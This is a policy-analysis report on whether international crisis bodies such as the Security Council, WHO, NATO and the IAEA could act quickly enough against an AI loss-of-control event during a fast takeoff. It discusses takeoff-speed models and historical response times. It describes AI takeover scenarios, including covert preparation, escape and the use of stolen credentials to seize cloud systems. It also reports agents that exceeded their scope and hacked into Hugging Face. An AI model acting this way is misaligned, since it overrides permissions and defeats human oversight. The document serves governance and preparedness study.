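# Whether international crisis mechanisms can act at the speed of a fast AI takeoff

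## What the question asks and the terms it needs

An international crisis mechanism is a standing arrangement through which governments warn each other, consult or act together in an emergency. Examples include the United Nations Security Council, the World Health Organization's rules on reporting dangerous outbreaks, and a telephone line between two capitals. Governments set these up for wars, epidemics and accidents. The question is whether any of them, or anything like them, could work against an AI system that has escaped human control while AI capability is rising very fast.

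Governments might have weeks or only hours to respond to such a crisis, and an organisation that needs ten days to agree on a text cannot help in an emergency that ends on the third day. Most doubts about speed concern multilateral bodies, which are organisations of many states that decide by vote, by consensus or through an official whom the members have empowered. Alternatively, a small group of states might act together, or one state might act unilaterally, meaning without the consent of the other states affected or the authority of an international body.

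### Fast takeoff, loss of control and takeover

A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI within days to months, which leaves institutions little time to adapt. Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to one of its chapters, Bostrom defined a slow takeoff as taking decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The definition used here is looser than his and includes some takeoffs he would call moderate.

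In Bostrom's model of takeoff speed, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it (optimisation power) divided by the problem's resistance to that effort (recalcitrance). Growth becomes explosive if the AI system itself begins to supply most of the effort, so that each improvement adds to the effort behind the next, and if the resistance doesn't rise just as quickly.

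*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines a related term, "intelligence explosion", as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. The group includes the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. It describes a loop in which AI systems take over more of the research and development (R&D) that produces AI. This amounts to a larger and faster research workforce, which builds better systems that enlarge the workforce again. Software is the quick route because a company can put an improved model to work almost at once, while better chips take time to manufacture. Diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as long training runs all work against this acceleration. The group calls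 the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably steer, constrain or stop an AI system, whatever the pace of progress. Some definitions are broader than others. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the strict definition from the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, in which one or more systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the research institute RAND, includes any situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results.

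Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviews 130 works, draws twelve concrete scenarios from them, and sorts these into three bands by severity and by how hard the harm is to interrupt. "Deviation" covers events too small or too easily stopped to count as a national emergency. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but not impossible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction. Deviation leaves little for an international response to do, and no response is possible after extinction, so the question is whether an international response can keep a bounded event from becoming strict.

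A fast takeoff and a loss of human control can each happen without the other. A fast takeoff could in principle stay under human direction, and Chan and colleagues list loss of control as only one of its three main dangers, alongside change that outruns society's ability to adapt and the erosion of checks on power. They also describe how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation coordinated outside their intended scope and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By their account, productivity gains from automated research had not yet reached the level that would set off an intelligence explosion.

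A gain in capability is also different from a takeover attempt, though people tend to confuse the two. A gain changes what a system could do, while in a takeover attempt the system seizes resources or access in order to put itself beyond human correction. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, sets out Bostrom's takeover scenario in four phases that clearly separate the two. Researchers first build a system that helps to improve itself. The system then becomes the main contributor to its own improvement and grows far more capable. Next it prepares covertly, behaving well while it plans and escaping if it needs to. Only then does it act openly. Apollo Research similarly distinguishes a "state of vulnerability", in which a system already has the capabilities, resources and permissions for a disaster, from the catalyst that triggers it.

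A government might see a capability gain in company data, for example in the share of research that AI systems produce, when nobody has come to harm and perhaps nobody has broken a rule. A takeover attempt would give it much better grounds for drastic measures but less time to take them. If Bostrom's covert phase is realistic, the first dangerous act may come well before the first one that anybody notices.

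### The response chain and the time available

The response chain is the five steps that must happen before a response can affect an event. Detection is noticing that something is wrong, and attribution is establishing which system, operator or state caused it. Notification is telling the people who can act. Decision is their choice of a measure, and execution is putting that measure into effect in the physical world.

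The last step, containment, means cutting off enough of what an advanced AI system depends on to operate at scale, which Gruetzemacher lists as data centres, networks, electric power, factories and robots. It might start with frontier AI compute, the large chip clusters on which companies train and run the most capable systems. He separates containment from the later job of removing the threat for good, because a hostile system could leave dormant copies behind and return once the restrictions lift. Containment is the part that has to happen in time.

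Notification also takes time. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as requiring developers to report within two days any incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and within five days any serious cybersecurity breach. These deadlines are short by regulatory standards, but in a crisis that leaves a day and a half to respond, a developer could meet the two-day deadline and still report too late.

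Two windows set the limit. The warning window is the time between the first usable sign of a fast takeoff and the first dangerous act by an AI system. The action window is the time between that first dangerous act and the point after which the harm cannot be reversed. With T for the time each step takes and W for the window available, the test is:

T(detect) + T(attribute) + T(notify) + T(decide) + T(execute) < W

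W depends on when governments are willing to start. If they respond to early signs, W begins at the first sign and includes both the warning window and the action window. If they wait for a dangerous act, W is the action window alone. Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a similar condition in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They conclude that states can restrain each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects only if spying and sabotage both consistently take less time than a rival needs to gain a decisive advantage.

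The following figures are invented and are not estimates. Suppose the action window is 48 hours and the steps take the times listed in the table.

| Step (invented hours) | Full chain | Without a decision step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect | 20 | 20 |
| Attribute | 30 | 30 |
| Notify | 6 | 6 |
| Decide | 24 | 0 |
| Execute | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 92 | 68 |
| Action window | 48 | 48 |

A standing order that lets an official skip the decision saves 24 hours, but the response still arrives 20 hours late. If investigators also cut attribution from 30 hours to 8, the total falls to 46 hours, just within the 48-hour window. If instead every step takes as long as before but the chain begins at a warning sign 72 hours before the first dangerous act, the window grows to 120 hours and the full 92-hour chain fits, including the decision.

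In real cases, steps can overlap. An official can pass on a warning while investigators are still working out whose system it is, and engineers can prepare a shutdown before anyone approves it. The sum is therefore the worst case for a given set of step times. Nobody will know W during the crisis, so in practice the inequality is about the odds of acting in time. Starting on weaker evidence improves those odds but causes more false alarms, and shutting down data centres or power grids does great harm in itself. A response can also be fast enough and still fail because the chosen measure doesn't work.

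### Four things a mechanism can do

For an international mechanism, "to act" can mean to pass on a warning, advise, authorise a measure or carry one out. A mechanism may be fast at one of these and much too slow at another.

An incident channel is a direct line that governments use only to warn each other of serious AI incidents. The line has to work, with a contact at each end and some agreement on what is worth reporting. Governments can send a warning without a vote and before they have established who was responsible for the incident.

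Advice takes longer because advisers must understand the system before they can say anything useful. The evidence will often be held by a company, or by a state that would rather not share it, so an expert panel's speed depends at least as much on access to that evidence as on expertise.

When people call international bodies slow, they usually mean slow at authorisation, which is giving legal or political permission for a measure such as shutting down data centres in several countries. The speed of authorisation depends heavily on whether members must make a new decision. They can avoid this through pre-delegated authority, which is power given in advance to a named official or body to act in defined conditions, or through an automatic trigger, which is a rule that a defined event sets off a defined response unless someone stops it.

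Finally, execution depends on the operators, utilities and national authorities that can disconnect a chip cluster. A resolution has no effect on the cluster until one of them complies. Gruetzemacher notes that when a system has spread across borders, the response requires either coordination between states or a violation of some state's sovereignty.

Incident classification schemes already reflect part of this division. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) sort incidents into those that require international coordination ("escalate"), those that warrant shared information or support ("alert") and those that need no international response ("discard"). They applied their criteria to ten documented incidents and classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The case they chose to represent loss of control, strategic misalignment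 by an autonomous agent, was classified as "alert". A body with no power to authorise anything could therefore handle the international response to an incident of that kind, since it would only need to inform and support.

### The main positions

Some hold that multilateral bodies are too slow to matter, but the premise behind this view also counts against national governments. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay on Bostrom's book, states the premise before disputing it: if takeoff lasts days or even hours, existing institutions have effectively no time to impede it. Gruetzemacher allows that certain kinds of loss of control could outrun human decision cycles altogether. Anyone who concludes that single states must act instead also has to claim that a state acting alone could respond in time when a multilateral body could not.

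Others think international bodies can matter if states delegate authority in advance. Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want the world to build an "Off Switch" before anyone needs it. This would be the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI activity everywhere. They say the US government, the Security Council or a coalition of states could control it, but they leave open who should and how many false alarms to tolerate. Such powers would also need agreed triggers, and in 2025 Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should prompt an emergency response. Gomez and colleagues would let a few kinds of event, including a developer losing control of a system, trigger escalation before any harm has occurred. They justify this when severe and irreversible harm is likely, there is little time to intervene,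 and no single actor can see both the danger and its results.

A third group sees the value of international institutions in what they do before the crisis. Chan and colleagues expect progress during an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking, so they want governments to prepare now and activate the preparations as evidence comes in. They suggest standard reporting on automated AI research, incident sharing between countries, tools to verify future agreements, emergency plans and war games. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar case, arguing that there will be no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, reason that if new technology makes catastrophic failures of coordination more likely, work on the mechanisms that prevent them becomes more important. In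 terms of the inequality, a slow body can spend years beforehand shortening the steps or lengthening the warning, even if it does nothing during the crisis.

Some people consider a very fast takeoff too unlikely to plan around. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide, lays out Bostrom's argument step by step and concludes that it does not hold. It also cites the economist Robin Hanson, who doubts that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the rest of the world, and the writer Kevin Kelly, who expects faster thinking to be held back by slower processes that it cannot speed up. If they are right, the outlook for institutions is much better. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that in a slow takeoff researchers would understand the threat much better while they could still adapt their work to it, and that concern would spread widely through society. However, much of this scepticism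 was about Bostrom's timescale of minutes to days, and a person can reject a takeoff of hours and still take one of several months seriously. The guide also predates the AI systems that, as Chan and colleagues report, now write most of the code at the companies that build them.

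## Takeoff models: how much time a fast takeoff would leave

Published estimates of takeoff speed range from minutes to decades, partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they measure between different start and end points. Nobody has estimated the warning window or the action window directly. The estimates cover how long a rise in capability, or in its effects, would take, and planners have to infer the two windows from that.

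### What the estimates measure

Bostrom sorts takeoffs into three classes by how long machine intelligence takes to go from roughly human level to far beyond it. He based the classes on reasoning about the effort put into improving a system and the system's resistance to improvement, not on measured rates.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for a sudden jump in a 2008 book chapter. He compared self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out if each fission causes fewer than one further fission on average and grows by itself once the average passes one, although the pile looks much the same just before and just after. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's premise that past this point self-improvement "reaches superintelligence on a timescale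 of weeks or less". Those weeks begin at the critical point, so years of ordinary-looking progress could come first and give no warning.

"Takeoff speeds", a 2018 essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, defines slow and fast takeoffs by the growth of world output. In a slow takeoff, output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within a single year. In a fast takeoff, the one-year doubling comes first. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because somebody would probably build a slightly worse version of any transformative system first, and that version would already change the economy. A slow takeoff would give governments years of warning through statistics they already collect.

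Economic output may give poor warning of a takeoff, though. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates the narrow capabilities that speed up AI research from the broad ones that raise economic output, and shows that the narrow ones could accelerate alone. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, in World Commerce Review, adds that explosive dynamics close to the threshold may take many decades to show in output. Normal growth figures would therefore not rule out a takeoff inside a few companies.

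Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centred model measures takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. It tracks how spending, chips and better algorithms reinforce each other during that time. Davidson's median estimate was about three years, with roughly a one-in-four chance of less than one year.

Davidson later moved to the research organisation Forethought and narrowed the question to software. He and Thomas Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), put about 60% on such an explosion compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% on it compressing more than ten years into less than one. One of them accepted as fair a reader's criticism that the model's range for how far software can improve was too narrow, and that a wider range would put more weight on the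 most dramatic cases.

The 60% applies only once AI systems have fully automated AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 METR study that asked for the unconditional probability that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. These numbers are compatible with Forethought's, since a person can doubt that full automation will come by 2029 and still expect it to go quickly when it does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) summarises a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, in which more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

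### The feedback loop and its formula

The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research runs fastest when AI improves algorithms. Better algorithms produce a more capable system from the same chips or let the same chips run more copies of a system. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes this software loop and two slower ones, in which AI improves chip technology and chip production.

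More researchers alone do not make progress accelerate, because ideas get harder to find. What matters is the return to research, which Daniel Eth and Davidson wrote as *r* in a 2025 Forethought paper: the number of times efficiency doubles when total research input doubles once. Suppose AI does all the research and each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce. The next doubling of efficiency then needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last one, and twice as many workers do it. So:

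time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and progress accelerates even without new chips or people. If r is 1, the pace stays constant. If r is below 1, the loop still speeds up research at first, but the effect fades. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) explains that a second, economic loop can make up for a weak return, because higher output pays for further research. That loop depends on investment and construction, so it is unlikely to matter in a crisis lasting weeks.

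### From a doubling rate to months of warning

Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, so it doubles about every 7.6 months. Suppose full automation makes research four times as fast, so that the first doubling takes about two months, and that AI systems become dangerous after five doublings, a 32-fold gain. Five doublings at the old pace would take a little over three years. The fourfold speed-up and the five-doubling threshold are invented, and the table shows what follows from them for different values of r.

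| Return to research (r) | Each doubling compared with the last | Months for five doublings | Length of the fifth doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 14.6 | 4 months |
| 1 | the same | 10.0 | 2 months |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 6.6 | 3.5 weeks |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 5.6 | 2 weeks |
| No diminishing returns | half as long | 3.9 | 4 days |

If governments learn of the automation on the day it happens, they have between four and fifteen months. If they learn of it from a report three months later, they have 2.6 months left in the r = 2 row and less than one in the bottom row. If they find only the last doubling alarming enough to act on, they have two weeks or four days. The warning time depends at least as much on when governments recognise the danger as on the value of r, and institutions can do far more to speed up recognition than to change r.

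A fast takeoff may be hard to recognise. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies often use new models internally for research before releasing them. Outsiders could therefore miss the first doublings. CSET also warns that more data may not settle the argument, because experts who disagree about how AI research works will read the same figures differently.

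### How quickly the loop can turn

Real improvement comes in steps, although the table treats it as continuous. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "generation time" to mean how long one pass through the loop takes. Developing a successor to the lithography used for today's best chips could take decades, and a better method for the main training run takes months. Scaffolds, the software wrapped around a model, can change in seconds, but Ord expects gains from rewriting them to run out quickly if the model stays the same.

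Some growth models imply that capability approaches infinity by a fixed date. Ord shows that this requires generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough, however large each improvement is. He thinks it much more likely that generation time has a floor. In his picture, automation shortens generation time until it reaches that floor, growth settles into a steady but very fast exponential, and capability eventually levels off.

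That makes the most extreme version of Yudkowsky's jump less likely, but it still leaves governments little time. In Ord's example, a measure grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Growth like this never becomes infinite in a finite time, but after twelve months of it, compounded monthly, the measure would be about 310 times its starting level. A minimum generation time also makes progress come in steps. If a training run takes two months, outsiders get at most six new models a year to examine, and each could be much more capable than the last. Ord lists losing the chance to learn from moderately powerful systems among the dangers of self-improvement.

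Limited computing power can also slow a takeoff. Some algorithmic improvements pay off only at larger scale, and Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability stalls at a level set by the available chips, no matter how good the algorithms become. Other improvements have little room to continue. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as efficient. They expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", which accelerate for a while and then stop. A spurt could still leave too little time for a crisis response. In the worked example, five doublings use up the whole warning window, even if growth then stops.

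### The evidence from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to establish whether the loop already sustains itself. Because people still do much of the research, their condition has more parts than the simple test of r:

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability per unit of efficiency > 1

They set the return at 1, since efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. For the last term they use 6.5, the slope that links training compute to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Nobody has measured the middle term well, so they solve for it and get 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. Each ECI point would have to make AI research 15% more productive. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7.

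They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point, which would mean the loop is not yet self-sustaining, although they think it is getting stronger. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent in February 2025, the benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, which works out to roughly that rate when compounded over 16 points.

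This conclusion depends heavily on which estimates are used. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency across the whole training process improves tenfold a year. If only that figure changes, the return to research rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the loop would already be past the threshold. Other corrections make that less likely. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which over the same 16 points would be 2 to 4% a point. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding work had grown 100-fold in six months, so research inputs are probably growing faster than threefold a year, which lowers the return. These downward corrections look stronger, so the loop has probably not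 passed the threshold yet, but the gap between 9% and 15% is not a measured safety margin.

Anthropic's other automation figures have similar problems. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the company reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But an engineer can merge eight times as much code without learning eight times as much about how to build a better model. A comparison of research decisions is more relevant. Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, against 50% for the Claude models of 2025, though Anthropic ran this comparison on its own models. Benchmark results in recent system cards, the reports that companies publish with their models, are mixed. AI systems generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem but fail most of the complex debugging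 tasks.

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, also answered "not yet". In May, Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. Under the formula, even such a system would not guarantee acceleration, because the return to research could be too low.

Progress can still be fast with a loop below the threshold. The condition assumes that companies add no chips or staff, but the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. That growth alone can raise capability quickly, at least until money, electricity or politics limits it. Local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

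### Months of takeoff, hours to act

All of these models estimate how quickly AI capabilities grow. They don't estimate how long a dangerous act would take, which depends mostly on what the system can access. For example, an AI system might need eight months to become capable of taking over a cloud provider's network, but only an afternoon to do it.

Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, breaks a fast catastrophe into a chain of six conditions:

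1. A superintelligent system exists.
2. It already has the knowledge it needs, or it lacks some.
3. If it lacks some, it acquires the rest quickly.
4. It turns knowledge into control over something catastrophic, and does so quickly.
5. Knowledge and control together are enough to cause the catastrophe.
6. It misuses that power quickly.

"Fast" here means minutes to a couple of weeks, and "slow" means months to years. This route leads to a fast catastrophe if every applicable link holds, but not if knowledge or control comes slowly. The first condition is stricter than many scenarios require, since a system could do enormous damage well short of superintelligence.

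The chain leaves two quick routes. In one, the means of catastrophe already exist, and the system only has to get past a thin layer of permissions to use them. In the other, everything the system needs is digital, so it can test ideas at computer speed. Luuk mentions financial transfers and the use of stolen credentials to reconfigure cloud systems as cases where an attacker could finish before anyone mounts a defence. Either route could produce an action window of hours, however long the takeoff lasts.

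A plan that depends on new physical technology is slower, because the system has to run experiments. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it only in 2012. Luuk illustrates the difference with a simulation in which an agent searches for useful discoveries and each test takes a fixed amount of time. An agent that chose experiments perfectly needed 9.4 time units when tests were digital and 902 when they were physical. If one unit were an hour, that would be about nine hours against more than five weeks. The gap mostly reflects the assumption that physical tests take 100 times as long as digital ones, and Luuk says the simulation is not an empirical model. The more useful result is that slow authorisation reduces a superintelligent agent's speed advantage over an ordinary one. When ten of the digital steps required it, the advantage fell from 8.6 times to 2.8, because an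 agent that wastes almost no time on bad ideas spends a larger share of its time waiting for approval.

Critics reply that automated laboratories could shorten experiments, that existing knowledge may already be enough for a catastrophe, and that a system could persuade people to give it access. The second objection seems the most serious for the action window, because no experiments would be needed. Luuk answers that control over tools and infrastructure would still be a bottleneck, but this is true only where those controls exist.

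Physical delay also helps governments only if it comes when they can use it. If a system escapes first and experiments afterwards, the action window may stretch to months. If it does the experiments beforehand, under cover of legitimate research, the delay lengthens the warning window instead, which helps only if somebody notices, and that isn't guaranteed. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised agent traffic in May 2026 but understood its significance only after an audit in July.

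### Scenarios and the windows they imply

The takeoff lengths below come from the named sources. The warning windows are inferences, and those for a software explosion depend on the worked example's invented inputs. The action windows marked "Luuk" use his ranges, but applying them to each scenario is an inference.

| Scenario | Length of takeoff (source) | Warning window (inferred) | Action window |
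| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sudden jump | Minutes to days (Bostrom); weeks or less (Yudkowsky) | None to a few weeks | Minutes to days (inferred) |
| Software explosion, digital attack | Over three years of progress in under one year (Davidson and Houlden) | 4 to 10 months if outsiders see the start; 4 days to 2 months if they recognise only the last doubling | Minutes to two weeks (Luuk) |
| Software explosion, with physical experiments after an escape | As above | As above | Months to years (Luuk) |
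| Compute-centred takeoff, digital attack | Median about three years (Davidson) | Up to about three years | Minutes to two weeks (Luuk) |
| Slow takeoff by world output, digital attack | A four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling (Christiano) | Several years | Minutes to two weeks (Luuk) |

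## The historical record: how quickly standing multilateral bodies have decided

Several multilateral bodies have reached a decision within a day of an event, as fast as the decision step in the worked example with a 48-hour action window. They have rarely changed anything on the ground in that time. The table separates the time to a decision from the time to a change on the ground for the Security Council, the World Health Organization (WHO), the military alliance NATO and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Longer intervals are in calendar days.

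| Body and case | From event to decision | From decision to effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security Council, Korea, 1950 | About 1 day to demand a withdrawal, 3 days to recommend military help | US air and naval forces already had orders; US ground troops first fought 8 days later |
| Security Council, Kuwait, 1990 | Under 1 day to demand a withdrawal, 4 days to impose sanctions, 119 days to authorise force | Air campaign began 49 days after the authorisation |
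| Security Council, Rwanda, 1994 | 40 days to authorise a larger force | A tenth of the troops were there after 69 days |
| Security Council, attacks of 11 September 2001 | 1 day to condemn, 17 days to bind states on terrorist finance | States had 90 days to report on what they had done |
| Security Council, Libya, 2011 | 11 days from the first protests to an arms embargo, 30 days to authorise force | Air strikes began 2 days later |
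| Security Council, Ukraine, 2022 | About 1 day to a vote, which Russia vetoed | None |
| Security Council, COVID-19, 2020 | 183 days from WHO's first news of the outbreak | Called for a 90-day truce; most wars went on |
| WHO, influenza, 2009 | 7 days from the US notification | Recommendations to states |
| WHO, Ebola, 2014 | 138 days from the first public report | The UN set up an emergency mission 42 days later |
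| WHO, COVID-19, 2020 | 30 days from first news of the outbreak | Many governments took strong measures only after 11 March, 41 days later |
| WHO, Ebola, 2026 | 2 days from a public statement by Africa's health agency | Recommendations to states |
| NATO, attacks of 11 September 2001 | 1 day provisionally, 21 days to confirm | Surveillance flights over the US began 7 days after confirmation |
| IAEA, Chernobyl, 1986 | Almost 3 days until Moscow announced the accident, 5 months to adopt a notification treaty | Treaty in force 1 month later |
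| IAEA, Fukushima, 2011 | About 90 minutes to the first alert, 10 days to a special board meeting | No power over the plant |

### When everyone can see what happened

Iraqi troops crossed into Kuwait at about two in the morning on 2 August 1990, when it was still the previous evening in New York. The Security Council adopted Resolution 660, which demanded that Iraq withdraw, before the New York working day began. Fourteen members voted for it and Yemen did not take part. The first three steps of the response chain took the Council almost no time, because an army crossing a border is easy to detect and nobody had to work out whose army it was.

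The Council was nearly as quick in September 2001, when it condemned the attacks on the United States within about a day. Its resolution named no perpetrator, so it did not depend on attribution. NATO did need attribution to invoke Article 5, the treaty clause that treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. On 12 September its 19 members agreed that the clause would apply if the attack had been directed from abroad. They confirmed on 2 October that it had been, after American officials briefed them on the evidence against al-Qaeda.

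Attribution took most of those 20 days, even though conditions for it were fairly good. The victim had the world's largest intelligence services and wanted to convince its allies. Luuk's analysis gives an action window of minutes to two weeks for a digital attack, which would have closed before NATO confirmed anything. But the provisional decision was clever because it let the allies settle the political question while investigators were still working, so they didn't need a second negotiation afterward.

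Under the International Health Regulations, a government should assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours and, if the event could be an international emergency, notify WHO within 24 hours of that assessment. A government can therefore take three days and still comply. In practice, WHO learned of COVID-19 from a public notice in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. It asked China for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, although the regulations call for a first reply within a day.

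WHO's director-general raises its formal alarm by declaring a "public health emergency of international concern", normally after hearing an Emergency Committee of outside experts. The committee on COVID-19 met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split over whether the evidence was strong enough. It met again on 30 January and agreed that it was, and the director-general declared the emergency that day. Between the two meetings, WHO's count of confirmed cases rose from about 580 to about 7,800. Some of the increase came from wider testing, but when a threat grows this fast, a committee that waits a week for better evidence will face a much larger problem by the time it decides.

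WHO has also delayed for reasons other than disputed facts. In 2009 it declared an influenza emergency a week after the United States notified it of a new virus. In 2014 it declared an Ebola emergency 138 days after Guinea's first public report of the disease, even though the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières had warned within about a week of that report that the spread was unprecedented. A review panel commissioned by WHO later called the delay unjustifiable.

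WHO declared no new emergency in 2025, and its Ebola declaration in May 2026 was one of its fastest. WAM's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in Congo, Uganda a global public health emergency* (2026) dates it to Sunday 17 May, two days after the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention reported 65 deaths and 246 suspected cases. According to dpa-AFX's *Ebola Outbreak In Central Africa Declared International Emergency*, WHO had not yet convened the Emergency Committee. The regulations allow WHO to declare an emergency before convening the committee if the affected state agrees that there is one. If the state does not agree within 48 hours, the committee must advise first.

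The two days are counted from a public statement, however, and a quick decision could not make up for the time the virus had already spread before it was detected. Business Today's *Why WHO has declared the Ebola outbreak in DR Congo and Uganda* (2026) reports that WHO believed the outbreak was already larger than the official counts, because so many of the first samples tested positive and infected travellers had reached Kampala.

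### The veto

Any of the Security Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block a substantive resolution. In June 1950 the Council could act on Korea because the Soviet delegate was boycotting it in a dispute over who should hold China's seat. He returned in August, and from then on the Council could do little about the war. The speed of the earliest case in the table therefore depended on a boycott that no permanent member is likely to repeat.

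The Council's response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was typical. The Council was already in session when the invasion began, and it voted on a draft resolution the next day. Eleven members supported the text, three abstained and Russia vetoed it. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain on proposals for peaceful settlement, but not on coercive measures. The Council then referred the matter to the General Assembly by a procedural vote, to which the veto does not apply. Six days after the invasion began, 141 states voted there to demand that Russia withdraw. Russia did not withdraw, and the Assembly can only make recommendations.

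COVID-19 may be the closer parallel to an AI emergency, because the danger crossed borders and had no army behind it. The Security Council did not adopt its first resolution on the pandemic until 1 July 2020, 100 days after the Secretary-General had appealed for a worldwide ceasefire. The main obstacle was a dispute between the United States and China over whether the text should mention the World Health Organization. Neither permanent member was defending an invasion, but they blamed each other for a shared problem, and that was enough to delay a text that asked very little of either.

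Consensus bodies have a similar problem, with more members able to block a decision. In February 2003, France, Germany and Belgium held up NATO planning for the defence of Turkey before the Iraq war. The other members eventually took the decision in a committee on which France did not sit.

Most of the companies that build the most capable AI systems are American or Chinese, so a permanent member would probably be involved in any loss of control serious enough to reach the Security Council. That member might not use its veto, because a government that could no longer stop a system on its own territory might badly want foreign help. A resolution asking other states to cut off copies that had spread abroad could pass in hours. A resolution that assigned blame or sent foreign inspectors into the member's data centres would be much less likely to pass.

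### Staff on duty

The Charter requires every Council member to keep a representative at UN headquarters at all times, so the Council can meet in the middle of the night. The IAEA built its equivalent only after the Chernobyl disaster. Reactor 4 exploded early on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant noticed radioactive contamination on the morning of 28 April, and Moscow announced the accident that evening. No general treaty required the Soviet Union to warn other countries sooner.

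Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the Chernobyl accident, too late for it to apply to that accident. It requires a state to notify others "forthwith" of an accident that may send radiation across a border, but sets no deadline in hours. Five months is very fast for a treaty, and was possible because the accident had alarmed many governments, the subject was narrow, and the duty placed little burden on them.

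The IAEA's emergency centre was on call around the clock when an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan on 11 March 2011, and it learned of the earthquake about 90 minutes afterwards. But the agency then depended on Japan for information about the reactors. The first hydrogen explosion at Fukushima came on 12 March, about 25 hours after the earthquake. The agency's director-general, Yukiya Amano, publicly pressed for more information before flying to Tokyo on 17 March, and its board held a special meeting on 21 March.

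Standing staff had therefore cut the time to a first alert from days to minutes, though useful advice still took a week or more. A similar office for AI could probably receive and pass on a warning within an hour, but it would have to wait for evidence, as the IAEA did.

### From a text to its execution

Nearly all the quick decisions in the table condemned, demanded or permitted something, which doesn't require the body itself to do any work. Resolution 660 demanded that Iraq leave Kuwait immediately, but Iraqi forces stayed for almost seven months. They left only after sanctions, an authorisation of force with a deadline of 15 January 1991, and then a war.

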